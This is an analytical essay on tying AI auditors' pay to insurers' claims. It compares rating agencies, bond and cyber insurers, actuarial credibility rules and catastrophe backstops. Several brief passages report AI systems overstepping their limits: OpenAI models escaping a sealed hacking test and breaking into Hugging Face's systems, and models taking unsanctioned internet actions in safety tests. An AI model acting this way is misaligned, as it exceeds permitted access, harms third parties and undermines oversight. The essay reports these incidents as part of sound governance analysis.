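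Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which looks like the issuer-pays model. Weil argues that this still works because the people who buy a lamp are usually the people it might hurt. They want a mark they can trust, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for rigorous tests. Weil thinks AI developers would feel less of this pressure, since a rogue model might attack a company that neither built nor used it.

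This cannot be the whole explanation, because investors in mortgage securities also stood to lose money if the securities failed, yet the agencies that issuers paid still graded those securities leniently. One difference is that UL tests products against a published standard, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. A bad design also soon causes fires in many identical products, whereas a bad AAA grade could go unnoticed for years. Finally, many regulated investors benefited from undeserved AAA grades, while lamp buyers gain nothing from an undeserved safety mark.

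Car insurers also share the cost of finding out which cars are dangerous. Suppose research costing $20 million a year would cut insurers' combined claims by $100 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save $10 million, so it would not pay for the research alone, though the industry would gain $80 million until premiums adjusted. In 1959 insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people, and carmakers cannot stop it from publishing a bad result.

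The institute's own research found that drivers of cars with its top rating in a frontal crash test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. Careful drivers may prefer well-rated cars, which would exaggerate the difference, but the ratings seem to measure real differences in safety. Weil puts more weight on the institute's ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car hits them. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for injured pedestrians and want fewer people to be hit. But insurers pay only up to the policy limit, and in many states the compulsory minimum for one injured person is between $25,000 and $50,000, far less than the harm a serious injury does.

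Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds two cases. The first began in the 1910s, when American states made employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers could no longer save much money by disputing blame, so they sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. That period also included the Great Depression, a world war and much better machinery, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

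Trout's other case is nuclear power. By the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. With 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every two centuries. Trout says the insurers' figure turned out to be of the right order of magnitude. They had almost no accident records to work from, but they would have had to pay for an error. (Trout now works for AIUC but did the research before joining it.)

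### The bond insurers' mistake

The bond insurers Ambac and MBIA also had their own money at stake. They had built their business on guaranteeing the bonds of American cities and states, which seldom default. Each guaranteed bond received the insurer's AAA grade. The companies called their method "zero-loss" underwriting, meaning they guaranteed only bonds on which they expected no claims.

In the years before the crisis, the insurers applied the same method to CDOs, usually guaranteeing the super-senior tranche, which ranked above the AAA one. In December 2007 MBIA disclosed that it had guaranteed $30.6 billion of CDOs containing mortgage securities, including $8.1 billion of CDOs made from other CDOs. The next month Ambac announced a write-down of more than $5 billion and lost its AAA rating from Fitch. S&P and Moody's downgraded both companies in June 2008. In 2010 Ambac gave banks $2.6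 billion in cash and $2 billion in notes to cancel its guarantees on $16.4 billion of CDOs. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy that November.

The bond insurers, much like the rating agencies, had relied on the cushion of lower tranches, the existing grades of the securities inside each CDO, and default records from years when house prices were rising. Having money at stake gave them a reason to look for the flaw in these assumptions, but no better data for finding it. The guarantees also brought in premiums without causing claims, so an auditor earning a share of their profit would have collected a commission every year until 2007.

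Thin capital made the danger worse. A smaller competitor, ACA, had about $425 million of capital behind $69 billion of guarantees, so a loss of about 0.6% would have exhausted it. ACA could not have paid for any losses beyond that, and the banks that had bought its guarantees would have borne them.

Two other bond insurers, FSA and Assured Guaranty, had the same kind of incentive as Ambac and MBIA but judged mortgage CDOs differently and largely stayed out of them. Assured bought FSA in 2009 and came to dominate what was left of the business. The stricter insurers did eventually benefit, but only after the others had failed.

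### Life insurers and the ratings of their own bonds

Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues (2025) write in *The transformation of the life insurance industry*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that most people saw AIG's troubles in 2008 as exceptional. They describe a newer problem in which life insurers hold bonds for decades to pay for their policies, and some seem to want lenient ratings for those bonds.

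U.S. state regulators make insurers hold capital against each bond in case it defaults, and the amount depends on the bond's rating. The Dodd-Frank Act ordered only federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, so the order did not cover insurance, which the states regulate. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) acknowledges that the association has accepted every SEC-recognized agency that applied, and that regulators are therefore "relying on them with no oversight".

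A change in capital rules made a good rating more valuable to insurers. Until 2021, they had to hold capital equal to 4.46% of a bond's value whether it was rated BB+ or BB-. Under the new scale, which has 20 steps instead of six, they must hold 3.151% for a BB+ bond and 6.017% for a BB- bond. An insurer with $100 million of bonds now needs $2.9 million less capital if they are rated BB+ instead of BB-.

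Many insurers now use private letter ratings, which the agency shows to the client that paid for them and does not publish. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), from the Structured Finance Association, a trade body, counts 8,229 private ratings among the securities insurers filed with the NAIC in 2024, or 42% of all filings, up from 25% a year earlier. More than 80% of the private ratings insurers use come from small and mid-sized agencies.

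NAIC analysts looked at 109 securities that had moved in 2023 from a grade by the NAIC's valuation office to a private rating. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that about 97% got a better grade, and that the average improvement was 2.74 notches, or steps on the rating scale. The DESK's *Ratings agencies spar in private ratings legitimacy debacle* gives the gap as 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. In May 2025 the NAIC (2025) took the analysts' report off its website for further editing, saying that people could misconstrue the information.

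KBRA (2025), a rating agency that issues many private ratings, objected that the analysts had examined only 109 of the 8,152 privately rated securities insurers held. This is a fair objection to using the figure as an average, because insurers would switch the securities that stood to gain most, and the NAIC's office may have graded some of them too harshly. But the sample can still help test whether insurers were shopping for ratings. If they were, almost every security that switched should have got a better grade, and almost every one did.

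Drexler and Polacek (2026) provide much better evidence in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Among bonds that American life insurers bought from 2020 onwards, they found that privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year, against 0.09% for publicly rated ones. Below investment grade, the two groups defaulted about equally often. After controlling for the bonds' other features, they estimate that private ratings were inflated by about one notch overall and three among the higher-rated bonds. These estimates rest on only 64 defaults of privately rated bonds, and the overall figure is of borderline statistical significance.

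They also tested why insurers used private ratings. Among large insurers, those facing the biggest increases in required capital under the new rules bought more privately rated bonds from as early as 2018, when the industry already knew the rules were coming. If insurers used private ratings to keep sensitive information private, as they say, the ratings should have spread equally among insurers that gained and insurers that lost from the rules. The difference peaked in 2021 and had vanished by 2025, after the NAIC began to demand the agencies' written reasons for each rating.

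How serious the problem is depends partly on who owns the insurer. At the end of 2024, private ratings covered 23% of investments at life insurers linked to private equity firms, against 8% at others, according to Aquilina and colleagues. They think secrecy "facilitates rating shopping". A private equity firm may also earn fees by creating the loans its insurer buys, so it profits from the volume of loans as well as their quality.

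The extra capital life insurers may need is large but probably not ruinous. Xuelin Li, Simon Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School estimate that they may need up to $4.5 billion more each year because private ratings understate risk, according to Institutional Investor. That is about 1% of the $481 billion of privately rated investments in their study. KBRA, a rating agency, replied that the calculation was hypothetical.

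Insurers seem to have understood the risk of privately rated bonds. Drexler and Polacek found that these bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Part of the difference compensates buyers for holding bonds that are harder to sell. But once the researchers accounted for the interest rate, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults, so buyers had priced the risk about right, and the lenient grade helped them only in the regulator's formula.

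Earlier evidence suggested that agencies are stricter when investors pay them. S&P's corporate bond grades, for example, were stricter before 1974, when investors paid for them. In this case, investors paid and would lose money on a default, but they still got lenient grades because they could use the grades for something besides judging the bond. An insurer might want an accurate opinion of an AI developer to set its price, and a flattering one to show its regulator or the reinsurers that take on part of the risk. If the same report serves both purposes, tying the auditor's pay to claims may not be enough to keep the auditor honest.

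Regulators have moved slowly. In August 2024 the NAIC gave its valuation office the power to challenge a rating, but KBRA's *Private Credit* notes that this power did not take effect in January 2026 as planned. NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record that the power was by then in operation, and that a working group had sent a plan to vet the rating agencies back for revision. The office can ask regulators to reject a rating only if its own assessment differs by at least three notches, so it could not act on a rating inflated by one notch, the average that Drexler and Polacek found. In October 2026, life insurers were resisting another change to the capital rules, this one for asset-backed securities, according to St. Clair's *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (2026).

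### Insurers as regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurance normally creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else will pay for their accidents. Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers have the means and the motive to reverse this. They can charge careless customers more, require deductibles, inspect customers, write safety codes, or refuse coverage. Because they see thousands of claims, they may also know more than a government agency about which precautions work.

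According to Trout, an insurer wants to attract customers with lower prices, reduce claims on the policies it has already sold, sell advice to large companies, and have customers who are safer than average. Trout also explains why an insurer might care more about safety than its customers do. When a homeowner builds in brick, the neighbours are safer too, and an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to count that benefit even though the homeowner does not.

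Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers sometimes regulate their customers, but only in limited ways. Insurers often lack the information to tell careful customers from careless ones, and an insurer that discovers a safer practice cannot stop its competitors' customers from copying it. Insurers can also protect themselves more cheaply by raising prices for everyone, capping payouts, or excluding the risk.

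Insurers are already excluding AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS cites a report that by April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do this, and calls it "regulating by withdrawal". A company without cover may decide not to use AI, which reduces accidents. But the insurer learns nothing about which systems are dangerous and has no need for an auditor.

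Much of the dispute is about how careful companies would be without insurance. Skeptics compare insured companies with companies that are careful because they must pay for their own accidents. Trout accepts that insurance can make such companies less careful, but argues that AI developers are already too careless, because they are racing one another and could not pay for a catastrophe. An insurer can therefore improve their behaviour only if it covers accidents that they could not pay for themselves.

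### Cyber insurance as a test

Cyber insurance is an example of how insurers handled a new, fast-changing technology that governments mostly left unregulated. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s, and by the late 2010s insurers were collecting several billion dollars a year in premiums in the United States.

CSIS finds that the market never developed a way to check customers' security in those 20 years, so insurers priced the risk without reducing it. It draws on a 2025 study in which Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed more attacks.

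The CSIS paper is less consistent about this than its summary suggests. Elsewhere it says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice and that their questionnaires became the standard checklist. Both claims can be true if companies followed the checklist mainly on paper. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. When it sold the policy, Travelers had accepted the company's statement that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers checked only when it faced a claim, and said the company had protected only its firewall that way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

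Checking after a claim costs the insurer little, because it investigates only the few customers that suffer an attack and still collects premiums from the rest. An inspection before the attack would have protected the customer and anyone whose data it held.

Trout disputes the gloomy account. Cyber insurers have recently begun scanning customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud companies, and they now agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. These changes followed a surge of ransomware claims around 2020, after which American insurers also roughly doubled their prices. Insurers can evidently become stricter when losses come quickly and often, although these scans reveal much less than an auditor working inside the company would find.

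But Trout also reports that cyber insurance has been profitable even when insurers relied on crude signs of risk such as a company's size and industry. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of careful customers, with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, and careless ones, with a 3% chance. It expects to pay an average of $20,000 a customer in claims, so to reach a 60% loss ratio it charges everyone about $33,300. Careful customers then pay more than their risk warrants and careless ones pay less, but the insurer still makes its usual profit.

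A competitor could use audits to find the careful customers and offer them a premium that matches their risk, about $16,700. It can win them only if an audit costs less than the difference between that and their current premium, which is also about $16,700. If the audit costs $10,000, competition will push insurers to be strict. If it costs $50,000, they will all keep charging by size. A thorough examination of an advanced AI model may cost far more than $50,000, but the largest developers' premiums would also be much higher.

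Cyber insurers have also reduced claims without reducing harm. Trout describes how, after a breach, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account could become evidence of negligence. This made the customer less likely to lose a lawsuit, but also less likely to learn how the attack had happened. An auditor whose pay depended on liability claims would have a similar reason to keep its criticisms out of writing.

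### When strictness pays

The cases suggest when an insurer profits from strict inspection and when it does better by selling more policies, excluding risks or raising prices.

| What matters | The insurer gains from strictness when | The insurer gains from volume, exclusions or higher prices when |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | An inspector can find faults that the customer can fix cheaply, as with boilers | Checking costs more than careful customers would save, as with much cyber insurance |
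| Paying for safety | Customers buy the inspection itself, or all insurers share the cost, as with car crash tests | One insurer pays and its competitors' customers benefit |
| Timing of claims | Claims come soon and often enough to expose a bad judgment | Premiums arrive for years before the first large claim, as with CDO guarantees |
| Size of losses | The insurer has enough capital to pay and keeps the risk | Losses would exceed its capital or the policy limit, or fall on reinsurers |
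| Legal blame | The law makes it pay without much argument, as with injuries at work | It can dispute blame, or cancel the policy after an accident |
| Use of the verdict | The insurer uses the verdict only to set its own price and terms | A good verdict also satisfies a regulator, as with private ratings |
| Freedom to withdraw | The law requires it to cover the risk | It may exclude the risk, as many insurers are doing with AI |

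Weil recognises several of these conditions, and wants developers to pay part of each loss as well as buy cover. A drawback of compulsory cover is that an insurer cannot attract new buyers by making accidents rarer and premiums cheaper, because every developer must already have a policy. It can only take customers from its competitors.

Weil's plan would also depend on who owns the insurer. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, insurers that a business sets up and owns to cover its own risks. An auditor that a captive hires and pays would in effect answer to the developer, which could have it dismissed even if its pay were tied to claims. A law that accepted a captive's policy as proof of insurance would therefore restore the model in which the audited company pays its auditor.

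Trout instead proposes a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together, like the one that covers some of the risks of American nuclear plants. No single developer would control its board. Each member would want easy audits for itself but strict ones for the others, since it would help pay for their accidents, so a majority would favour strictness on most questions about a single company. The members would have less reason to be strict about a practice they all shared, such as releasing models after too little testing, because a stricter rule would slow them all down.

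## How well insurance losses measure an auditor's work

An insurer that wants strict audits still has to work out which of its auditors are strict. It sees every claim its customers make, but one claim, or one year without claims, is weak evidence of how strict an auditor is. The insurer has to compare claim rates across many customers, which is slow because accidents are rare.

### How long it takes to catch a lax auditor

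Suppose 2% of an auditor's clients make a claim each year if the audits are sound, and 3% if they are lax. With 200 clients, the insurer should expect four claims a year from sound audits and six from lax ones. One year's claims can't reliably distinguish the two, because a lax auditor has about a 28% chance of four claims or fewer, and a sound one has about a 21% chance of six or more.

To do better, the insurer has to collect more policy-years, each of which is one client insured for one year. It also has to decide how often it can bear to be wrong. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of accusing a sound auditor and to insist on an 80% chance of catching a lax one. If the insurer already knows the claim rate after sound audits, p₀, and wants to detect a higher rate, p₁, the number of policy-years it needs is about

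n = {[1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

In the formula, 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed value exceeds 5% and 20% of the time. For rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives (0.230 + 0.144)/0.01, or 37.4. Squaring that gives about 1,400 policy-years, which is seven years with 200 clients. In that time a sound auditor would have 28 claims on average and a lax one 42, and the insurer would act if it counted 37 or more.

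The answer depends heavily on how lax the auditor is. The table keeps the sound rate at 2%.

| What the auditor does | Claim rate | Policy-years needed | Years with 200 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every audit is lax, which doubles claims | 4% | 390 | 2 |
| Every audit is lax, which raises claims by half | 3% | 1,400 | 7 |
| Half the audits are lax, which raises those clients' claims by half | 2.5% | 5,200 | 26 |
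| One audit in ten is lax, with the same effect | 2.1% | 123,000 | 616 |

The last row is closest to the kind of capture researchers have observed. Efing and Hau found that rating agencies favoured the issuers that brought them the most business. An auditor could be lenient with only its biggest clients for its whole career without anyone being able to tell from the claims.

These figures also assume that the insurer knows the 2% benchmark. If it has to compare two auditors instead, it needs about 3,000 policy-years from each, or fifteen years with 200 clients apiece. A 2% rate is realistic for cyber insurance, a related kind of cover. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives a yearly claim rate of 1.54% among more than 100,000 customers of the cyber insurer Coalition. But claim rates can change. Coalition's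 *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that businesses are twice as likely to suffer a cyber incident as they were five years ago. If claims grew that fast, the claim rate among a sound auditor's clients would rise from 2% to 3% in about three years.

Insurance losses can reveal a difference in safety quickly when the difference is very large. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, cites a 2024 study of Waymo's driverless cars by Di Lillo and colleagues. It counted nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, which was 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers in the same areas would have caused. Eleven claims were enough to show a difference because human drivers would have caused about 100. But *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that 6.1 million miles were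 too few to judge how often severe collisions happen. An auditor is unlikely to cut its clients' accidents by nine tenths, so measuring its effect from losses would probably take more data.

### The rule of 1,082 claims

Actuaries have long had to decide how far to trust a short record. In 1916 the actuary Albert Mowbray wrote that a rate is credible if it very probably lies within a set percentage of the true one (quoted in Atkinson 2019, *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*). Actuaries usually ask for a 90% chance of being within 5%, which leads to their best-known standard for a credible rate, 1,082 claims.

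If claims are independent and all the same size, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. An insurer that expects N claims will typically be off by about √N. In a normal distribution, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so an insurer that wants the number of claims to fall within 5% of N 90% of the time sets 1.645 × √N equal to 5% of N. Solving gives N = (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

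At a 2% claim rate, it takes about 54,000 policy-years, or 270 years with 200 clients, to produce 1,082 claims. That many claims would place the rate between about 1.9% and 2.1%. The insurer needs fewer claims to catch a lax auditor, because it only has to tell 2% from 3%.

When a record has fewer than 1,082 claims, actuaries give it a weight of √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims, and put the rest of the weight on the rate they assumed before. If a lax auditor's clients make 42 claims in seven years, a rate of 3%, and the insurer had assumed 2%, the record gets a weight of about 20%. The insurer would then estimate the clients' claim rate at 20% × 3% + 80% × 2%, or 2.2%. If it based the auditor's pay on that estimate, the pay would reflect only a fifth of the difference between the observed and assumed rates.

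An insurer needs more claims to judge an auditor when the claims cluster or vary in size. Hansen's *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* accepts 1,082 claims as enough to estimate their frequency only if the customers are alike and their accidents are independent. Under the general formulas in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, the standard doubles to 2,164 if claims cluster so that the variance of their number is twice the average. If claims are independent but the insurer wants to estimate their total cost, and the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice the average size, it needs 1,082 × (1 + 2²), or 5,410. Claims do vary this much in practice. Coalition's ransomware claims averaged $262,000 in 2025 and its email-fraud claims $27,000. An auditor's pay will therefore depend less on luck if the insurer counts claims instead of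 adding up their cost, though the auditor then has no extra reason to prevent the expensive ones.

Jang applied a more flexible version of the method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. It gave each city's own record a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Jang also points out that the standard method assumes a stable risk, while each software release changes the risk the insurer covers. An insurer would have the same problem with an AI developer that replaces its model twice a year, because most of a seven-year record would concern models no longer in use.

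### Late claims and shared failures

A bad audit may take years to produce a claim. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of asbestos, where people who breathed the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later. By then it was too late for insurers to correct the harmful behaviour by raising premiums. Some scholars also suspect that underwriters underprice policies whose claims arrive years later, because their successors will have to deal with the claims.

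Delayed claims also make differences between auditors harder to detect. If only 30% of claims arrive within a year of the audit, the insurer must at first distinguish a claim rate of 0.6% from one of 0.9%, which takes about 4,700 policy-years of data instead of 1,400.

Depending on the type of policy, a late claim can count against the wrong auditor. An occurrence policy covers accidents that happen during its term, whenever the victim sues, while a claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during its term. Suppose one auditor passes a hiring tool in 2027, another takes over in 2029, and rejected applicants sue in 2030 under a claims-made policy. Tying pay to that year's losses would penalize the second auditor for the first one's mistake. The insurer should match each loss to the audit and model version it came from. It can then hold back part of the fee for several years, but that part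 should be small, since delaying pay by only three months weakened the loan officers' effort in Cole and colleagues' experiment.

Claims may also arrive together, since many of an auditor's clients may use the same model. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon on insurers' fear of a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Suppose 100 of the auditor's 200 clients use one model, and a faulty update causes claims at 30 of them in a week. The auditor then has 34 claims that year instead of four, and it may have had no way to prevent those 30. The bond insurers' losses on CDOs also came close together, after years with hardly any claims.

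The insurer can count the update as one event and cap what the auditor pays for it. It can also compare auditors. If 30 in 100 of one auditor's clients had a claim after the update, and only five in 100 of another's did, the second group probably had better safeguards, and the insurer will have learned more from one bad week than from several ordinary years. The comparison works only if the insurer knows which systems its customers run. The research memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* lists less visible connections between customers, such as shared software libraries, datasets and cloud regions.

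### Harm that never becomes a paid claim

Insurers exclude most of the dangers that an AI auditor might find, so those dangers never affect pay tied to insurers' losses. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that shows whether eight kinds of business insurance cover each of 14 AI risks. Cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for nine. The other 90 are excluded. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

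Other harms would not lead to a claim under any policy. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with elections. Many small accidents also go unrecorded. The 2020 Waymo paper cites an official estimate that 60% of car accidents that damage only property are never reported to the police. An insurer can require auditors to test for excluded harms and can check that they did, but it has little reason to pay for this, so a government or a foundation may have to.

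Insurers and customers also argue about what a policy covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, a review written with help from some 700 heads of corporate security advised them to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for damage by a rogue agent, and an auditor that had passed the agent would then keep its bonus despite the damage. Insurers' losses can also overstate harm. The research memo cites RAND Corporation reviews in which 42% to 50% of minor car-injury claims were exaggerated or had no merit.

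Trout proposes resolving such disputes through clearer and stricter liability law, which would make legal manoeuvres less profitable than preventing harm. Without a change in the law, the insurer could appoint an independent assessor to decide what harm each incident caused and whether a competent audit would have found the fault. The auditor's pay would depend on those findings, whether or not the insurer had to pay the claim. A measurable trigger is simpler where one exists. Munich Re's aiSure policy, for example, pays when a system's accuracy falls below a level that the insurer and customer agreed in advance.

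### Clients an auditor would rather avoid

Some clients have more accidents than others, regardless of the quality of their audits. In 2025, Coalition's customers with more than $100 million in revenue had a claim rate of 5.72%, against 1.21% for those with less than $25 million. Suppose two equally sound auditors have clients only from these two groups, and large clients make up 20% of the first auditor's clients and 40% of the second's. Their expected claim rates would be 2.1% and 3.0%, a gap almost exactly as large as the one between the sound and lax auditors above. An auditor paid on raw claims would therefore have an incentive to drop its large clients, including the careful ones.

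The insurer can compare the claims from each auditor's clients with those it would expect from clients of the same size and industry. This comparison is only as good as the insurer's categories. The research memo gives the example of two AI laboratories in the same tier, only one of which tests its models rigorously. The auditor would see the difference and could avoid the worse laboratory, but the insurer would expect the same losses from both. If the insurer assigns clients at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the auditor cannot choose, and the insurer doesn't have to know which clients are riskier. With only a handful of large developers, one auditor might still draw the hardest cases, so the insurer would need to rotate the assignments.

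### Auditors too small to pay

In the earlier example, deterring the auditor required an expected loss of $300,000, which meant making it pay $6 million per claim. An auditor with only $1 million has an expected loss of at most $50,000 from a false pass, whatever its contractual share of claims.

The delay before claims arrive makes this worse. Trout notes that owners of firms with slow-developing liabilities often take out the profits and leave too little to pay the eventual claims, a practice economists call looting. An insurer could demand a $6 million deposit, but few small audit firms could raise it.

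Making a smaller penalty more likely is cheaper. If the insurer repeats half of all audits and always recognises a false pass in those it repeats, a $600,000 fine gives the same expected loss of $300,000, and the auditor with $1 million can pay it.

### Catastrophes

Insurers, like other firms, can lose only so much when the damage is extreme. Weil concedes that such risks are unlikely to affect premiums. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing that much harm would cause $1.6 billion of expected harm a year. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so even an insurer that risked all of it would expect to lose $2 million a year, or 1/800 of the expected harm. An auditor with $1 million would expect to lose $100 a year. Actual cover is far smaller than $20 billion. CSIS cites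 a report that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

Past losses are also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. After 1,400 policy-years without one, an insurer could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance per policy was below about 1 in 470.

Trout is more hopeful about insurers with a lot at stake, because they cannot wait for claims and have to study the danger itself. In studies of pollution insurance, cover seemed to reduce disasters such as leaking storage tanks, but for frequent small spills it had little effect or made matters worse. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price a rare danger fairly well once they have thought of it, as with nuclear accidents. They had not thought of the September 11 attacks or the business closures during the pandemic.

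One of Weil's three remedies for harm that insurers cannot cover is to make all the leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes. Friedman (2025) develops this idea in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. If a developer could not pay for a disaster, the others would cover the excess in proportion to how risky each of them was, giving them a reason to watch one another and share safety research. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from figures such as computing power and revenue.

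But even together, developers could not pay for the worst cases. Six of them with $100 billion each would cover less than 4% of $16 trillion. A charge based on computing power is also a poor incentive, because a developer could not lower it by being more careful. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes the same criticism of the fees that American nuclear plants paid for government cover, which depended only on maximum power output. To reward care, someone would have to judge how careful each developer was, which is the auditor's job.

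Another remedy is a public backstop, in which the government pays part of the losses above some level. The United States has had one for terrorism since 2002, with a limit of $100 billion a year, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare one for AI. This would help victims, but the government would bear losses that might otherwise have made insurers strict. Trout answers that governments end up paying for disasters anyway, so they may as well charge for the risk in advance. CSIS adds that officials would struggle to decide what counted as one event, because a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, whereas the roughly one hundred American reactors are at known sites under one regulator.

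Trout would have the government insure developers directly and charge a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts, including developers. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain assumptions, respondents can then expect to earn the most by answering honestly. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests leaving its answers out when setting its fee. Researchers have tested the method only a little. The government could not pay claims either if a disaster destroyed the state.

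Weil's oldest proposal is for courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a developer nearly causes a catastrophe. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, or an expected $100 million a year, and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. Damages of $10 billion for the smaller accident would cost the developer an expected $100 million a year, and such accidents would happen often enough for courts to see them.

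Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts might not find smaller accidents that are closely related to the catastrophe, and their estimates of the connection would vary widely. The signal to developers would also be so indirect that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* that the method fails if a catastrophe is unlikely to give any warning. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also agreed that developers might eliminate the warnings without making a catastrophe much less likely. His answer is to base the damages on how closely the risk of smaller accidents tracks the risk of catastrophe, which Trout doubts courts can estimate. If the developer's policy excluded punitive damages, they would not affect an auditor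 whose pay depended on the insurer's losses.

Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary claims, such as better security and closer monitoring, protect against catastrophes too. That is plausible for failures like the Hugging Face break-in. But Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and asked it for logs and computing power, so even that break-in may never appear in an insurer's loss records.

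### Faster measures than claims

An insurer can learn about its auditors sooner from events that happen more often than claims. The table compares three measures, all at a 5% rate of false accusations and an 80% chance of detection. It assumes ten near misses for every claim, and for rechecks it uses the rates of false passes in Gujarat under the new and old systems.

| Measure | Rate with a sound auditor | Rate with a lax auditor | Observations needed |
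|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 2% | 3% | 1,400 policy-years |
| Near misses | 20% | 30% | 110 policy-years |
| False passes found by rechecks | 5% | 29% | 14 rechecks |

With 200 clients, near misses would reveal the lax auditor in about half a year if clients reported them all. Safety researchers already count such events. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

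Outside a test, however, someone has to choose to report a near miss. A good auditor may teach its clients to notice and record near misses, which would make the auditor's own record look worse. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. An insurer could use such reports to choose which audits to repeat, and tie the auditor's pay to the results of the repeat audits.

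Rechecks can also miss faults, because the second team tests only for dangers it already knows about. If it uses the same checklist as the auditor, both will miss the same faults. Claims arrive slowly, but they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. If clients that passed both the audit and the recheck keep having the same kind of accident, the insurer should change the test, and fining the auditor for having followed the old one would be unfair.

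## Who pays for AI audits in 2026

An insurer can use claims or rechecks to discipline an auditor only if the two have a contract, and in 2026 they rarely do. AI companies pay for many of the audits of their own systems, and charities and governments pay for much of the rest. No contract made public by early December ties an outside audit firm's fee to an insurer's claims.

### Testing the most advanced models

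In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. METR, a non-profit that tests how much models can do unaided, had 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The British government's AI Security Institute was larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

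A private evaluator funded by a foundation does not need the developer's fee, but it still needs access to the developer's model. Developers choose whether to take part and how much access to give. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. A government institute that relies on developers' consent faces the same problem, even though taxpayers pay its staff.

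In Strausz's model, the fear of losing future business keeps a certifier honest, because that business comes from buyers who trust its verdicts. An evaluator of frontier AI models depends on the developer for future work, so the same fear encourages leniency. Having an insurer pay the evaluator instead would solve this only if the insurer could also insist on access, for example by refusing to cover a developer that shut the evaluator out.

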